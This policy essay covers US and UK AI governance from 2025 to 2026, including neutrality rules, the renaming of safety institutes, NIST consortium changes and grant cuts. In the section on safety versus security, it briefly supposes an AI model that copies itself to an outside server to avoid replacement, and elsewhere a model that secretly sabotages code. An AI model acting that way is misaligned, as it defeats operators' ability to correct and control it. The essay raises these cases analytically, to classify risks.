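The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) told the FTC that a federal rule against slanted AI would itself be government control of speech. They argued that hardly anyone would call the same policy consumer protection if it applied to newspapers. An agency would announce that readers rely on newspapers to be accurate, then require any paper that put an undisclosed political aim ahead of accuracy to change its editing or print a prominent warning. The agency would also decide whether the warning was good enough.

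The groups also rely on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on content moderation, in which the majority wrote that it was not for government to "un-bias" private expression. They also point out that the proposed neutrality rule is not itself neutral. The examples of hidden agendas they quote from it are a developer who wants to correct "historical injustices" and one who pursues "so-called 'equity'", and none involves a developer who slants a model to the right. A future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate or vaccines, and the groups say they would oppose that too.

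The administration's best reply is that a government may decide what the tools it pays for should do, just as a school may choose its textbooks, and that a vendor that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. Trump's July 2025 order rests on this argument. He wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how AI models work in the private market but had a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The three groups accept much of this, writing that the order "may well be permissible" for models that the government itself buys.

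The reply has limits, because in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require organisations that took its money for AIDS work to adopt its view on prostitution as their own. A federal agency can ask for a neutral model for its own staff, but its legal position would therefore be weaker if it made a contract depend on what the company's chatbot tells the public. These cases are hard to separate in practice because developers usually sell close versions of one model to everybody. Crowell also notes that the federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so its terms can affect how companies design their products. Trump seemed to want that effect, since at the signing he encouraged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology".

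The reply does not help the FTC, since the commission is not buying anything. It has to rely on its power over deceptive advertising, which is narrower than its proposal. If a company advertised that its chatbot had passed an independent test for political slant and no such test had taken place, the commission could act without judging the chatbot's answers. A company that only calls its model helpful and accurate has not made a claim that can be checked in this way. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes the commission's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertisements for sugary food aimed at children. The *Washington Post* mocked the commission as a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers.

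The proposal also fits badly with the White House's March 2026 request that Congress restrain agencies from dictating what AI platforms tell people. For example, if an FTC investigator asked a company why its chatbot talks about equity, the company might change the chatbot's answers just to end the inquiry, long before a court could decide whether the commission was entitled to ask.

### Can anyone define neutrality?

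The FTC writes as if models had natural, truthful outputs that developers then distort. The three digital rights groups reply that models have no such outputs. A language model first learns to predict text by training on writing that is full of people's opinions. It is not much use for answering questions until developers train it further on examples and on people's ratings of its answers, and somebody has to choose the examples, the raters and the instructions they follow. The groups cite the researchers David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who warn that even raters who were representative of their society would probably pass on its prevailing assumptions.

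This shows that every model reflects human choices, but not that all those choices are equally slanted, just as the lack of a perfectly impartial judge does not make every judge corrupt. Jillian Fisher and colleagues take this view in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), which also proposes ways to approximate neutrality.

Political neutrality can be defined in several ways, which lead to different answers. If a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, a model could decline to take a side, describe the main arguments, or report what most economists or most voters think. Each of these responses is neutral in some sense. A model that aimed for the midpoint between the two American parties would have to change its answer whenever either party changed its position, and its answer would look odd in Britain or Japan.

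Equal treatment of matched requests is the easiest standard to test, and Vought's guidance comes close to it by mentioning prompt pairs. The standard also suits both parties, since a Democrat who asks for an essay against a tax cut and a Republican who asks for one in favour want the same service. It would have detected the refusal to celebrate white people's achievements, but not the problem with Gemini's images of popes, for which the first principle, truth-seeking, is the right test.

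The two principles can also conflict. The parties disagree about whether Joe Biden won the 2020 election, but the question has a true answer, and a model that gave both sides equal weight would violate the first principle to satisfy the second. Trump's list of suspect concepts raises the same problem. If a federal employee asks a model whether banks turn down Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances, a truthful answer has to discuss the research on discrimination in lending. A nervous vendor might train the model to avoid the subject because "systemic racism" is on the list, in which case the government's demand for unbiased answers would make this one less accurate.

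## How government bodies dropped the word "safety"

In February 2025, three weeks after Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias", governments began removing the word "safety" from the names of their AI bodies. By May 2026 the British institute, the American institute, the international network linking them and NIST's consortium had all dropped it. Britain replaced it with "security", and the Americans chose "standards and innovation". The names alone are poor evidence of how the bodies' work changed, because a body's name and its work can change independently.

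### Safety and security

Engineers usually use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against people who intend harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It defines a safe system as one that avoids causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain, and a secure system as one that withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

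They illustrate the difference with an example, simplified here, in which Alice sends Bob the number 4,152 and the sum of its digits, 12. If noise on the line turns the 5 into an 8, the digits add up to 15, and Bob knows that something went wrong. This check doesn't protect against Eve, who intercepts the message and changes the number to 9,152 and the sum to 17. To stop Eve, Alice needs cryptography, such as a check value that nobody can compute without a secret key she shares with Bob.

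An AI system can likewise have either safety or security without the other. A self-driving car may drive well but be vulnerable to hackers. A medical system may keep patients' records secure but give some patients worse advice because of bias in its training data. Lin and colleagues therefore count bias as a safety problem, and they put the risk of human extinction from a misaligned system under safety too.

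Safety and security often overlap. A hacker who takes over a car can make it crash, so poor security can cause a safety failure. Misuse is harder to classify. If a user tricks a chatbot into ignoring its rules and writing malicious code, Lin and colleagues call that a security problem, because someone deliberately exploited a weakness. But a fraudster who asks a chatbot for a polite letter from a bank may not need to break any rule. The chatbot works as its makers intended, and only the fraudster's purpose is criminal. Governments still tend to treat this as a security problem, because the result is a crime.

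The distinction between safety and security works least well when a model itself acts against its operators. Suppose a company lets an AI model manage its computers, and the model copies itself to an outside server when an engineer prepares to replace it. Nobody attacked the system or wanted this result, so by Lin and colleagues' definition it is a safety failure. Yet the company would respond with security measures, much as it would against a dishonest employee, by limiting the model's access, logging its actions and having someone check the logs. Lin and colleagues list malicious insiders among the adversaries that security has to deal with, though they mean human insiders.

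A government that replaced safety with security in this strict sense would stop work on both bias and loss of control, but the British government stopped only its work on bias.

### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international meetings on AI. The British had called the first, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. The title of the second, held in Seoul in May 2024 when Biden was still president, already left out the word "safety".

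Vance drew attention to the change in his speech, recalling that the British summit had been named after AI safety and saying that his own subject was AI opportunity (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). His best-known line is that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Vance, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

Vance's main argument was economic. He said that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations and unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. But one of his four main points was that American AI must stay free from ideological bias and must not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". He cited social media as an example of bad regulation, complaining that the European Union's Digital Services Act makes American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation".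 He accepted that the internet should be safe for children, but said that protecting a child from a predator is quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation.

Vance used the word "safety" for things that deserve separate answers. The economic complaint applies to any test that delays a new model, but the complaint about speech does not apply to tests for dangerous abilities such as weapon-making.

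Business groups liked the speech. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The speech did not itself change any agency's duties. But the US AI Safety Institute's director had left that month, and its staff had no part in the summit, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

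### The British institute

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", and he thought this was what the public expected of such a body.

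On the same day, 24 February, Kyle described the change differently in a written statement to Parliament headed AI Security Institute. He said that the name matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The letter announces a limit on future work, while the statement implies that the team had never done much of the work being limited.

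The institute's 2023 plan had four areas of testing, which makes a comparison possible:

| Area in the 2023 plan | Kyle's position in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abilities useful to criminals and attackers | The main focus, with a new criminal misuse team working with the Home Office |
| Effects on society, including bias | Bias is a matter for other programmes in his department |
| Strength of a system's safeguards | Not mentioned |
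| Loss of control | Still covered, as a risk "from the models themselves" |

There was some confusion about whether the institute would still study loss of control. When the news came out, Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at the danger of AI running amok. But both of Kyle's later documents cite the *International AI Safety Report* on this danger and conclude that the country "cannot afford to ignore" such risks. Kyle therefore uses "security" to include harm from a model that nobody has attacked or misused, which Lin and colleagues would call safety. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly.

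The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. The joint British and American test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet lends this some support, since it had already left bias out three months before the renaming.

But work on bias had been part of the institute's job. As prime minister, Rishi Sunak had said that it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. According to Meyer, it had invited applications for grants to study, among other things, whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases in transport and the emergency services. Kyle and Hogarth could fairly say that security was always the larger part of the institute's work, but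 not that nothing would change, since the work on bias was ending.

Kyle's phrase about "deciding what counts as bias" also makes the lost work sound more political than much of it would have been. For example, a tester could count how often an ambulance service's software for transcribing emergency calls gets the address wrong for callers from Glasgow and from London. If it makes twice as many mistakes with the Glaswegians, the service needs to know, and measuring this doesn't affect anyone's freedom of speech.

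Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies AI and society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such problems could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear whether anyone else in government still had a plan for them. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

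When Meyer asked who would now monitor bias, the government did not answer. Ten days later, Kyle wrote in his letter that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies, and through its work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure that businesses and others adopt AI responsibly. This only partly meets Birtwistle's point about a plan. The institute's advantage was that its specialists tested the most advanced models with the cooperation of the companies that built them, and Kyle did not say that either programme would do this.

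Meyer thought the change was part of a British strategy of falling into line with Trump. In the same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, saying it gave too little "practical clarity" about global governance and did not address harder questions of national security. The timing fits both Meyer's reading and Kyle's own account, and a government that wanted both closer ties with Washington and more work on crime would have acted the same way.

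### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, tied a renaming to the censorship argument more directly than any other official. On 3 June 2025 he announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

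Lutnick gave no example of censorship. The institute's standards were voluntary, and compulsory reporting had ended with Biden's order in January, so it is unclear which limits he was lifting. It is also odd that he called national security a pretext, because that is the part of the institute's work he kept. At his confirmation hearing, he had praised NIST's scientists, and its AI work in particular (Fortune, 2025).

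The new centre, CAISI, would continue much of the institute's work. It would make voluntary agreements with AI developers, as the institute had done with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also test models for abilities that might threaten national security, and keep working with the departments in the institute's national security taskforce.

Lutnick also gave it several jobs that sound more like trade policy than testing:

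- comparing the abilities of American systems with those of adversaries, and following the state of international competition
- checking adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control them) and for foreign influence
- guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments
- helping to ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards

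The new list left out authenticating AI-generated content, studying known impacts and reducing algorithmic discrimination, all of which had been among the institute's tasks in 2023. These were the tasks closest to AI ethics and to the disputes about speech.

It was unclear whether CAISI's work would cover loss of control. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. An official could argue that nobody has demonstrated the risk of an AI escaping human control, or that "such as" leaves room for it. The list does mention "covert, malicious behavior" by AI, but only in adversaries' systems. CAISI would clearly have to investigate a Chinese model that secretly sabotaged its user's code on its maker's instructions, but the list doesn't make clear whether it would have to investigate an American model that did so without instructions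 from anyone.

By March 2026, CAISI had five focus areas, according to a NIST presentation (NIST, 2026). Two were about security, namely the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. The others were the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, and competition with China. Testing for dangerous abilities was no longer a separate focus area, though it could fit under the two security ones.

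The centre has since changed its name again, this time for a reason unrelated to safety. In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites and reports. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for the new term. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so an ordinary spam filter now counts as Super Intelligence. Most people in the field use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical machine far cleverer than any human.

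The order changed the term but kept its definition, and the old term still appears in some federal documents. A State Department page that promotes "Super Intelligence" also uses "AI" four times, and half of the twelve research projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their titles. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep the old term.

Under the new vocabulary, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says that the White House had recently become involved in the centre's work and that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), calls the centre tiny and adds that it has no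 permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

That last fact matters more than either change of name, because outsiders cannot examine results they never see. When the institute published its test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, anyone could read what it had looked for and object to it, including a conservative who suspected political motives. The administration remained interested in testing. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it had not released the text by September.

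### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes kept its name for about a year. Its ten founding members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement, the network described its members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

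In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's changing priorities and the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, talked about trust, which the government hoped would persuade more people and businesses to use AI.

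No official mentioned Trump or censorship. But the American and British members had already dropped "safety" from their own names, so belonging to a network of safety institutes would have been awkward. Nearly every government can also accept the words "measurement" and "evaluation", whatever it thinks about the risks.

The network's work seems to have changed less than its name. Its members exchanged knowledge about testing from the start and continued to do so under the new name. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the British coordinators describe a new focus on the science behind the tests. The network later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, which the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents. A method for measuring how often a model gives dangerous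 answers is equally useful to a "safety" institute and a "measurement" network, but it doesn't determine which answers the members will choose to measure, and that remains an open question.

### The NIST consortium

The consortium of outside organisations that works with NIST has left the most detailed paper trail. Its founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), and its later documents all describe a new "measurement science" for AI. They differ on what that science should promote:

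| Date | What the consortium should promote |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| May 2026 | "the development and use of AI" |
| October 2026 | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

The 2023 notice also listed 17 areas in which members might offer expertise. In early March 2025 NIST sent members a revised research agreement, which *Wired* first reported. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The earlier agreement had treated bias as discrimination. According to Biometric Update, it encouraged members to find and correct discriminatory behaviour in models, particularly over gender,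 race, age and economic inequality.

Biometric Update says that NIST told the scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Smith's narrower account is closer to NIST's published lists. A university could leave fairness out of its work for the consortium and study it elsewhere with other money. But a company or laboratory that wanted to stay on good terms with the government could see which subjects were now unwelcome. By April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the campaign against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners.

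Smith, who directs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that much of what NIST dropped is about whether products work. Smith and colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Compared with its answers to standard American and British English, its answers to the others showed 9% less comprehension and were 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension. If a government office uses a chatbot to explain benefits, speakers of Indian English may get poorer help.

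The figure for comprehension is Smith's strongest evidence, because a model that misunderstands a question has failed by anyone's standard. Whether an answer is demeaning is more a matter of judgement, and a sceptic could ask who judged the answers. Smith concludes that calling fairness research "ideological" is itself an ideological stance. That goes too far as a general rule, since some of that research does rest on disputed ideas about equality, but it is a fair criticism of NIST's revision, which removed the whole category. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the administration's policy a "witch hunt in academia".

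By October 2026, NIST's published list had shrunk to 11 areas. NIST had also removed "trustworthy AI", red-teaming, cooperation between humans and AI, and "socio-technical" methods (which study a system together with the people who use it). The only new area was security vulnerabilities. Removing red-teaming is puzzling, because it is a standard security technique with no particular political slant. Perhaps NIST thought the new area covered it, or perhaps the term had become too closely associated with Biden's order.

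NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026 and said that this reflected its broader goals, among them innovation and the use of American AI. It was acting on a recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Judging by the six task groups that NIST set up, the actual work is less of a break with the past than the new wording suggests:

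- The first drafts standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
- Another builds tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for an existing NIST programme.
- A group on evaluation methods looks for gaps in the science of testing.
- The Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group, known as BENGAL, works on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.
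- A documentation group writes templates that developers can use to describe their data, models and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group restarts work that the old consortium had begun.

A researcher from the 2023 consortium would recognise most of this as AI safety. The BENGAL group has "bias" in its name, and its brief includes misinformation, a word that the Action Plan called for NIST to delete from its risk framework. BENGAL works with IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. An analyst who receives a false report from a chatbot may give bad advice to a general. Misinformation here means a fault in the model's output, and officials who object to the policing of posts have no reason to object to fixing it.

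NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, confirm that much of the previous work will continue. They also say that activities would "resume in earnest" in August, which implies that they had slowed or stopped. It is hard to establish how much the consortium had done before then. The founding notice promised "open and transparent" work, but FedScoop points out that NIST never published records of the group's meetings, goals or achievements. The lack of records dates from the Biden years, before the consortium was renamed.

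The revised agreement makes a fuller public account less likely. It limits what members may say about the consortium to one set paragraph, which describes their purpose as promoting "innovative and secure development and use of AI". Members may repost NIST's own announcements, but NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against anyone who goes beyond the agreed text. Organisations often accept such terms when working with a government, and membership is voluntary. But a university researcher who wanted to write a newspaper article saying that a task group was neglecting discrimination would apparently have to send NIST the draft first.

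## Investigations, funding cuts and their effect on researchers

A university that dislikes NIST's limits on what consortium members may say can leave the consortium. Since 2023, researchers and companies have had less choice about other government actions, which range from a polite letter to cancelled grants and a Pentagon blacklist. Some of these actions are things any government has to do, though opponents tend to call all of them political pressure.

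### Priorities, oversight and retaliation

Suppose a university team has a federal grant to build software that detects faked voices. The government may stop funding such software because it would rather pay for battery research. This is ordinary priority-setting, and voters elect governments partly to do it. A senator may ask what the team bought with the money and whether the software works, which is oversight. Congress also oversees how officials use their powers, even when no grant is involved. But if an official threatens the university's cancer research because the team's leader criticised the president, that is retaliation. A threat can work as well as a penalty, since people may give up lawful work to avoid trouble.

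The amount of harm is a poor guide to whether officials meant to punish or intimidate researchers. A budget cut can close a laboratory that nobody wanted to punish, and a threat may frighten people who lose nothing. Officials also rarely admit to a bad motive. It is more useful to ask whether the harm extends beyond the money or programme in dispute, and whether the official reason applies to the people harmed.

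### Questions from Congress

In December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about the AI Safety Institute's plans to fund outside research. According to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), they complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism. They pointed out that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They wanted NIST to award money openly and to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other researchers.

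This was a good example of oversight. The members asked about public money before NIST had spent it, and they did not rule out any subject or viewpoint. Their complaint about scope and definitions also had a basis, since researchers had argued for years over how much "AI safety" should cover. They asked NIST for a briefing, which let it reply in private.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, has opened several more combative inquiries. In 2024 he asked four agencies about AI staff whose salaries came from outside organisations, under a programme that lets universities and some nonprofits lend employees to the government. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* names Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook billionaire and prominent effective altruist, as the funder of fellows at the Commerce and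 Defense Departments and the National Security Council. This too was oversight, because an official who helps write AI policy while a donor pays the salary has a possible conflict of interest, whatever the donor believes. Cruz weakened a fair question by adding that "algorithmic discrimination" was an "alarmist phrase" meant to justify policing AI.

In April 2025 Cruz began investigating the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit that had received federal grants in February 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* quotes his letter at length. He suspected that the Forum had used the grants to promote state AI laws, including a Texas bill that would have made developers liable for algorithmic discrimination. He also accused it of hiding its past by editing its press release about the grants. The original release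 announced grants "to Advance White House Executive Order of Artificial Intelligence". After Trump revoked that order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants, the Forum changed the title and removed the references to equity, which Cruz called "Orwellian".

The current version, the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Awarded DOE and NSF Grants to Advance Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, describes a network of experts who will study ways of sharing data without exposing personal information. If that is what the grants paid for, the new title is more informative than the old one, which advertised the work's connection to a president. But the Forum kept the February 2024 announcement online under the new title without noting the change on the page. A dated note would have addressed most of Cruz's complaint.

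The inquiry counts as oversight because it concerned whether the Forum had spent federal grants properly. Cruz's letter also listed the Forum's comments to federal agencies and its support for "so-called 'gender-affirming care'", neither of which is evidence that it misused a grant. The Forum had already stopped supporting a group of state lawmakers working on AI bills, saying it did not want "misperceptions" about the group to affect people's view of its wider mission. Cruz wondered whether Trump's order was the real reason.

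In March 2025 Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia. He asked whether Biden officials had pressed them to censor AI models, as his staff had alleged three months earlier. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* describes the request as covering nearly all communications since January 2020 about moderating or suppressing an AI system's inputs or outputs, including the companies' internal discussions of their contacts with officials.

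The House Judiciary Committee lists these requests as letters, separately from the subpoenas it issued in the same weeks, although Engadget calls them subpoenas, which would have made them compulsory. Jordan was investigating how officials had used their power, so this was oversight even though no grant was involved. The requests could also have produced the evidence that his staff's 2024 report lacked, such as an email in which an official linked a penalty to a demand about a model's answers. But engineers who expect Congress to read internal messages may stop writing down worries about a model's behaviour.

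Engadget's report includes no response from the companies. Jordan did use subpoenas in a related inquiry into censorship by foreign governments, and technology companies handed over thousands of documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

### Cruz's list of 3,483 grants

Cruz's largest inquiry concerned the National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at universities. The Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research* announced in October 2024 that more than $2 billion had gone to projects that promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist perspectives". Cruz's staff had searched the public summaries of NSF grants for 699 words and phrases. In an appendix to the report, the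 Senate Commerce Committee staff explain how they narrowed the list:

| Step | Grants left |
|---|---|
| All NSF grants from January 2021 to April 2024 | 32,198 |
| Keep those with at least one keyword | 29,099 |
| Remove those with only one keyword | 25,981 |
| Keep those that match a formula for phrases such as "cultural bias" | 12,295 |
| Again remove those with only one match | 6,580 |
| Remove scientific uses of words such as "black" and "barrier" | 3,514 |
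| Read 1,461 grants individually and remove 31 | 3,483 |

Nine in ten of all the grants contained at least one keyword, so the staff could learn very little from a match alone. The list includes "female", "status", "climate research", "biased" and "discrimination". A researcher who wrote that biased hiring software can cause discrimination would have used two of the keywords.

The later steps removed many mistakes but not all. *Your Eyes May Widen at What Ted Cruz Designates as 'Woke'* (Philip and Song, 2025), a ProPublica investigation, describes a $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved. It seems to have made the list because the plants "diversify" and because the project would support a young female scientist. Charlotte Lindqvist, the biologist who leads the project, called the experience "very frightening". Another grant was for sensors that detect infectious diseases. Its summary used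 "POC" to mean "point of care", but the abbreviation also stands for "people of color".

Democratic staff on the House Science Committee found more cases, including a study of leopard seals, whose females are larger than the males, and a computer vision project whose summary says that neural networks are "strongly biased towards" an image's textures rather than its shapes. "Biased" here is a technical term unrelated to discrimination or politics. Grants on the list that mention artificial intelligence total $217 million. The largest grant on the list, $29 million, went to a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Its director, William Gropp, said he did not know why the grant was listed, "because we're an AI resource for the nation".

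Hicks (2025), a philosopher of science who uses similar techniques, points out in *Weaponized metascience* that removing every grant with only one keyword match should leave none to remove the second time. Yet the second attempt removed 5,715. Hicks suspects a serious reporting error or a faulty program. A more innocent explanation could be that the staff changed what they were counting. A grant that mentioned "cultural" and "bias" might have had two matches at first but only one when the formula looked for "cultural bias". The staff did not publish the formula, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

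None of these rechecks measured how many of the 3,483 grants were listed by mistake. Philip and Song asked an AI model to explain why each grant might be "woke" and concentrated on the ones where it had no answer, which is a good way to find errors but not to count them. The Democratic staff estimated that more than 70 grants did not belong on the list even by Cruz's standards, by applying the 2% error rate among the grants Cruz's staff had read to the whole list. But Cruz's staff had already removed the errors they found, so the rate should apply only to the 2,053 unread grants, which gives about 44. Even that is a rough guess, because Cruz's staff read all the grants above $1 million rather than a random sample.

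Other grants do fit Cruz's description. One gave three universities $5 million to build "an intersectional learning ecosystem toward gendered racial equity in artificial intelligence education". A senator may reasonably think this is a poor use of science money.

Many scientists, however, used the suspect words because of the law. Since 2010 Congress has required NSF to consider a project's "broader impacts" on society, and one of the seven goals the law lists is to increase the participation of women and underrepresented groups. So an application for brain injury research might end with a promise to speak at a Girl Scouts event. In Dominic Boyer's study of flooding in Houston, the suspect words may have come from NSF's standard description of the funding programme, which the agency wrote during Trump's first term.

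The list still counts as oversight, because Cruz was examining public spending and his staff published enough of their method for others to find its faults. But in the accompanying announcement he also criticised individual professors for their political views, including what they taught about the war in Gaza. Judging a scientist's grant by the scientist's views on Israel is closer to retaliation than to oversight.

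Cruz's list also gained practical importance in February 2025, when he published the full database. He asked for "significant scrutiny" of the awards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF*, although his staff had individually read no more than half of them. At the time, NSF was checking its existing grants against Trump's orders on DEI. WBHM's *Sen. Ted Cruz’s list of ‘woke’ science includes self-driving cars* reports that NSF staff were using parts of Cruz's keyword list for this.

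### Cuts at NSF and NIST

Cruz had also attacked NSF's support for research on misinformation. His staff counted 105 such grants between 2021 and 2023, worth more than $66 million. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship* gives examples. The smallest, a $16,014 grant to the University of Oklahoma, best supports his case because it funded software that would let public officials notify social media companies about misinformation, the kind of contact at issue in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, told Cruz "very categorically" that the agency did not engage in censorship or regulate content.

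In April 2025 Panchanathan changed the policy. NSF (2025) states that it will not support research aimed at combating misinformation "that could be used to infringe" Americans' free speech rights to advance a preferred view of public questions. The agency began cancelling grants that did not match its new priorities. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) counted about 430 cancelled grants, worth $328 million. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk, reported 402 cancelled grants and $233 million in savings.

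Work on misinformation made up only a small part of the cancelled grants. Nextgov/FCW found nearly two dozen cancelled projects covering disinformation, election security, the protection of physical systems from hackers, and cybersecurity scholarships. Many of the other grants were meant to bring more women and minority students into science.

NSF was setting priorities when it changed its policy. It announced that it would no longer support research on misinformation, but the researchers who lost money could still apply for grants on other subjects and were free to study misinformation with funding from elsewhere. An administration that thinks such research helps officials censor people is not obliged to fund it.

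The way NSF carried out the policy is harder to defend. Cancelling a grant halfway through can waste work that taxpayers have already paid for. NSF also refuses to hear appeals because it does not accuse these researchers of wrongdoing and so, it says, there is nothing to dispute. A scientist whom NSF accused of breaking a grant's terms would have a better chance to respond. The NSF staff union objected that the agency's own programme officers could not see how the decisions were made. Sources told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE was behind the cuts, and NSF declined to comment.

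The official reason also fits poorly with some of the cancelled work, such as deepfake detection, which Nextgov/FCW lists among the affected subjects. A bank that uses a detector to recognise a cloned voice asking for a transfer is not suppressing anyone's opinion.

The planned cuts at NIST raised the question of whether officials chose the AI Safety Institute's staff for dismissal because they worked on AI safety. In February 2025, news reports said that the administration planned to dismiss as many as 500 of the agency's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan was aimed at people still on probation, usually those in their first year. Meyer (2025) explains in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new.

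DOGE was dismissing probationary workers across the government, and the plan would also have affected NIST's programme for semiconductor factories, which has nothing to do with AI safety or speech. Axios concluded at the time that it was unclear whether the institute had been targeted for its work or its staff were just the easiest to fire. On that evidence, the cuts were a crude form of priority-setting. Vance's speech in Paris a week earlier gave staff good reason to suspect that the institute had been targeted for its work, but the timing does not prove it.

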